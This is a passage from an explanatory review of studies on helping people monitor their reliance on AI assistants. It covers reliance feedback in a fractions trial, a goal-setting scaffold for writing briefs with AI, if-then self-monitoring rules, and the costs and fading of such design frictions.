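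The evidence for better test scores depends on combining the groups, because the two assistant groups in the table differ by five percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight. The reward had no detectable effect on either outcome, but it consisted of points with no cash value, so a stronger incentive might have worked.

Feedback seems to have reduced repeated requests for full answers, but it did not stop people from asking for one. About 39% of people with the plain assistant asked for a full answer at least once, as did 38% of those with feedback. Among those who asked, the average was about four answers with the plain assistant and about three with feedback.

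There was also little harm for the feedback to prevent, since people with the plain assistant scored only three points below those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may have been protected because the assistant offered only guidance at first, or because they saw the correct solution after each problem. About 31% of this group never used the assistant. Feedback might make more difference with a chatbot like the one in the Turkish trial, which would solve the problem straight away.

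It is unclear whether the feedback made learners more aware of their reliance. The feedback had no measurable effect on how well they predicted their scores or on the AUC of their confidence ratings, though a six-question test could have missed an effect. The researchers did not ask learners to estimate how much help they had requested, so they could not check whether learners had overlooked their reliance in the first place.

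The feedback could have reduced requests for answers without making participants more aware of their reliance. It reminded them that practice matters, and most people would see which end of a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant" was better. Some participants may have already known that they were asking for answers, and asked less often because the system had commented on it. No group received the same message about practice without the record of their own behaviour, so the trial can't separate the effect of the message from that of the record.

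### Setting goals before the AI writes

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested help offered earlier, when people were deciding what to ask for. The help was a scaffold, which is temporary support that guides someone through a task. Each of 297 workers wrote two professional briefs with an AI. For the first brief, 153 had the scaffold and 144 had the same interface without it.

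After a worker with the scaffold typed an initial request, the system generated controls tailored to it, which prompted the worker to specify the brief's goals and divide the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. Someone asking for a brief on a new office policy, for example, might have to decide who would read it and what those readers needed to know. Workers could also revise the controls by typing instructions in ordinary language.

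Briefs written with the scaffold were more actionable, better organised and more clearly framed. This alone is weak evidence that people's thinking had improved, because the AI had more detailed instructions to follow.

The second brief is a better test because everyone wrote it without the scaffold. The workers who had used it earlier still wrote better briefs, and they set clearer goals and broke the task down better in their prompts. They had apparently learned a way of working they could use without the scaffold, at least within the same session. About three days later, they also seemed to remember the topics of their briefs better.

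The scaffold made the work feel harder, and workers who used it rated the AI as less helpful, even though they wrote better briefs. Kewenig and colleagues conclude that people who judge a tool by how easy it feels can underestimate its value. Harvard physics students had similarly underrated the classes in which they learned more.

But the workers' ratings may have been partly fair, because they had done more of the planning themselves and the AI had in one sense done less for them. They also never used both interfaces on the same brief, so they could not see how much the scaffold had improved the result.

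People in this trial planned better and gave clearer instructions, which is an improvement in control. The main results do not show that they judged the quality of their briefs or the AI's share of the work more accurately. Kewenig and colleagues also did not register their analyses in advance, so other researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies heavily on the smaller findings, such as the one on recall.

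### Rules that people can apply themselves

Like other interface changes, a reliability card alters the setting in which people make choices, and it helps only while it is on the screen. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues favour boosting, which aims to leave people with a skill by teaching them simple strategies they can use with any system. People can also change their own setting, which Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call self-nudging, for example by giving a chatbot a standing instruction to argue the other side.

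They identify four points at which people could monitor their use of AI and act on what they notice. Each has its own if-then rules, a format taken from research on helping people carry out their intentions. The table gives one rule for each point, with the closest evidence, which comes from trials of other methods rather than of the rule itself.

| Point | Rule | Rule tested? | Closest evidence |
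|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | If the decision has real consequences, consult an independent source | No | A scaffold for setting goals improved briefs |
| Calibrating confidence | If a reply feels unusually smooth and convincing, ask for the strongest counterargument | No | Contrasting replies reduced overconfidence |
| Detecting drift | If you keep rephrasing the same question, pause or ask for alternatives | No | Feedback within one session reduced requests for answers |
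| Acting | If you are about to act on the AI's advice and the stakes matter, make an independent check first | No | Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance |

The rules for starting and acting may be easier to follow because they depend on the stakes, which people can often recognize. Someone about to change their medication knows that a mistake could be serious, however good the chatbot's reply seems. An independent check also adds evidence from outside the conversation.

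The rule for calibrating confidence depends on users noticing that a reply feels unusually smooth. If every reply reads that way, they may not notice and may never apply the rule. They must also judge the counterargument. A chatbot can argue persuasively against true claims as well as false ones, so a user who lacks the relevant knowledge may become less sure of everything.

The drift rule addresses a difficulty seen in the health study, where many participants kept rewording the same symptom. But people also rephrase a question because it was unclear the first time, which has nothing to do with drift. And someone whose opinions have shifted slowly over several months may never ask the same question twice. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues also suggest a regular review, perhaps weekly. Users would not have to notice a warning sign first, but they would need some record of their earlier views.

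Some evidence suggests that people can learn to monitor themselves better. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite research in which feedback on the accuracy of people's self-judgements helped them tell their right judgements from their wrong ones. Among studies of AI use, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of language models in a science task.

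Kewenig and colleagues describe another experiment, in which students who had to produce ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first but made the largest gains on a later task without it. A student could adopt this as a personal rule, but it is unclear whether people would keep to it without a teacher or experimenter.

A strategy counts as a boost only if people keep using it after whatever taught it is removed. Kewenig and colleagues tested this by removing the scaffold for the second brief. The fraction trial did not test it, because participants had no further practice with the assistant after the feedback stopped. Their unaided test measured how well they could do fractions, not how they would have used a chatbot afterward.

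### Extra effort, annoyance and fading effects

Prompts to reflect could add to the load they are meant to reduce. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested four features that slow people down, including a timer that locked them out. All four clearly increased the workload people reported compared with ordinary ChatGPT, but none clearly increased it more than the others.

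Extra work can be useful. The scaffold increased the load on workers, but they put the effort into planning, and their briefs improved. In the fraction trial, people who received feedback did not find the practice problems harder, and their average rating of mental effort was slightly lower. The rating question was about the problems, so people may have left out the effort of reading the feedback.

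Another approach is to reduce what users have to judge. Tankelevitch and colleagues distinguish supporting people's metacognition from designing systems that demand less of it. A reliability card may do some of both, since people don't have to guess how well the AI does a particular job. Asking people to reflect gives them another task, and the comparison by Welsch and colleagues offers little reason to think that reflection helps by itself.

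Users' annoyance with these designs may be harder to overcome than the effort the designs require. The designs that worked best in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment were the least popular, and the scaffold made an AI seem less helpful. In Kewenig and colleagues' trial, the two groups ended up about the same size, so the extra steps do not seem to have driven many people away. But participants were earning £20 an hour and could not switch to a plain chatbot in another window.

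Ordinary users can avoid restrictions on an AI tool by switching to another one. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which people got around restrictions on an AI tutor when an unrestricted one was available, and other research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system. These findings support giving users feedback that leaves every option open. But a company that chooses features by user ratings might still remove one that improves people's work, because users would rate the product higher without it.

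It is also unclear how long any of the benefits last. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues warn that effects may "wash out" with repeated use. The fraction feedback covered one practice session, and the workers wrote their second brief soon after the first. The test three days later measured what workers remembered about their topics, not whether they still wrote better prompts. People might also stop reading a card after seeing it repeatedly, as they do with many notices.

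A card could avoid some of this by appearing only when the AI is likely to fail, but that requires knowing when failure is likely. Researchers running an experiment with 12 planning problems can choose ones whose answers they can score. There is no such set of scored problems for someone asking a chatbot how to plan a parent's care or whether to leave a job. A card with the wrong figure could also make them more confident in bad advice than they would have been without a card.
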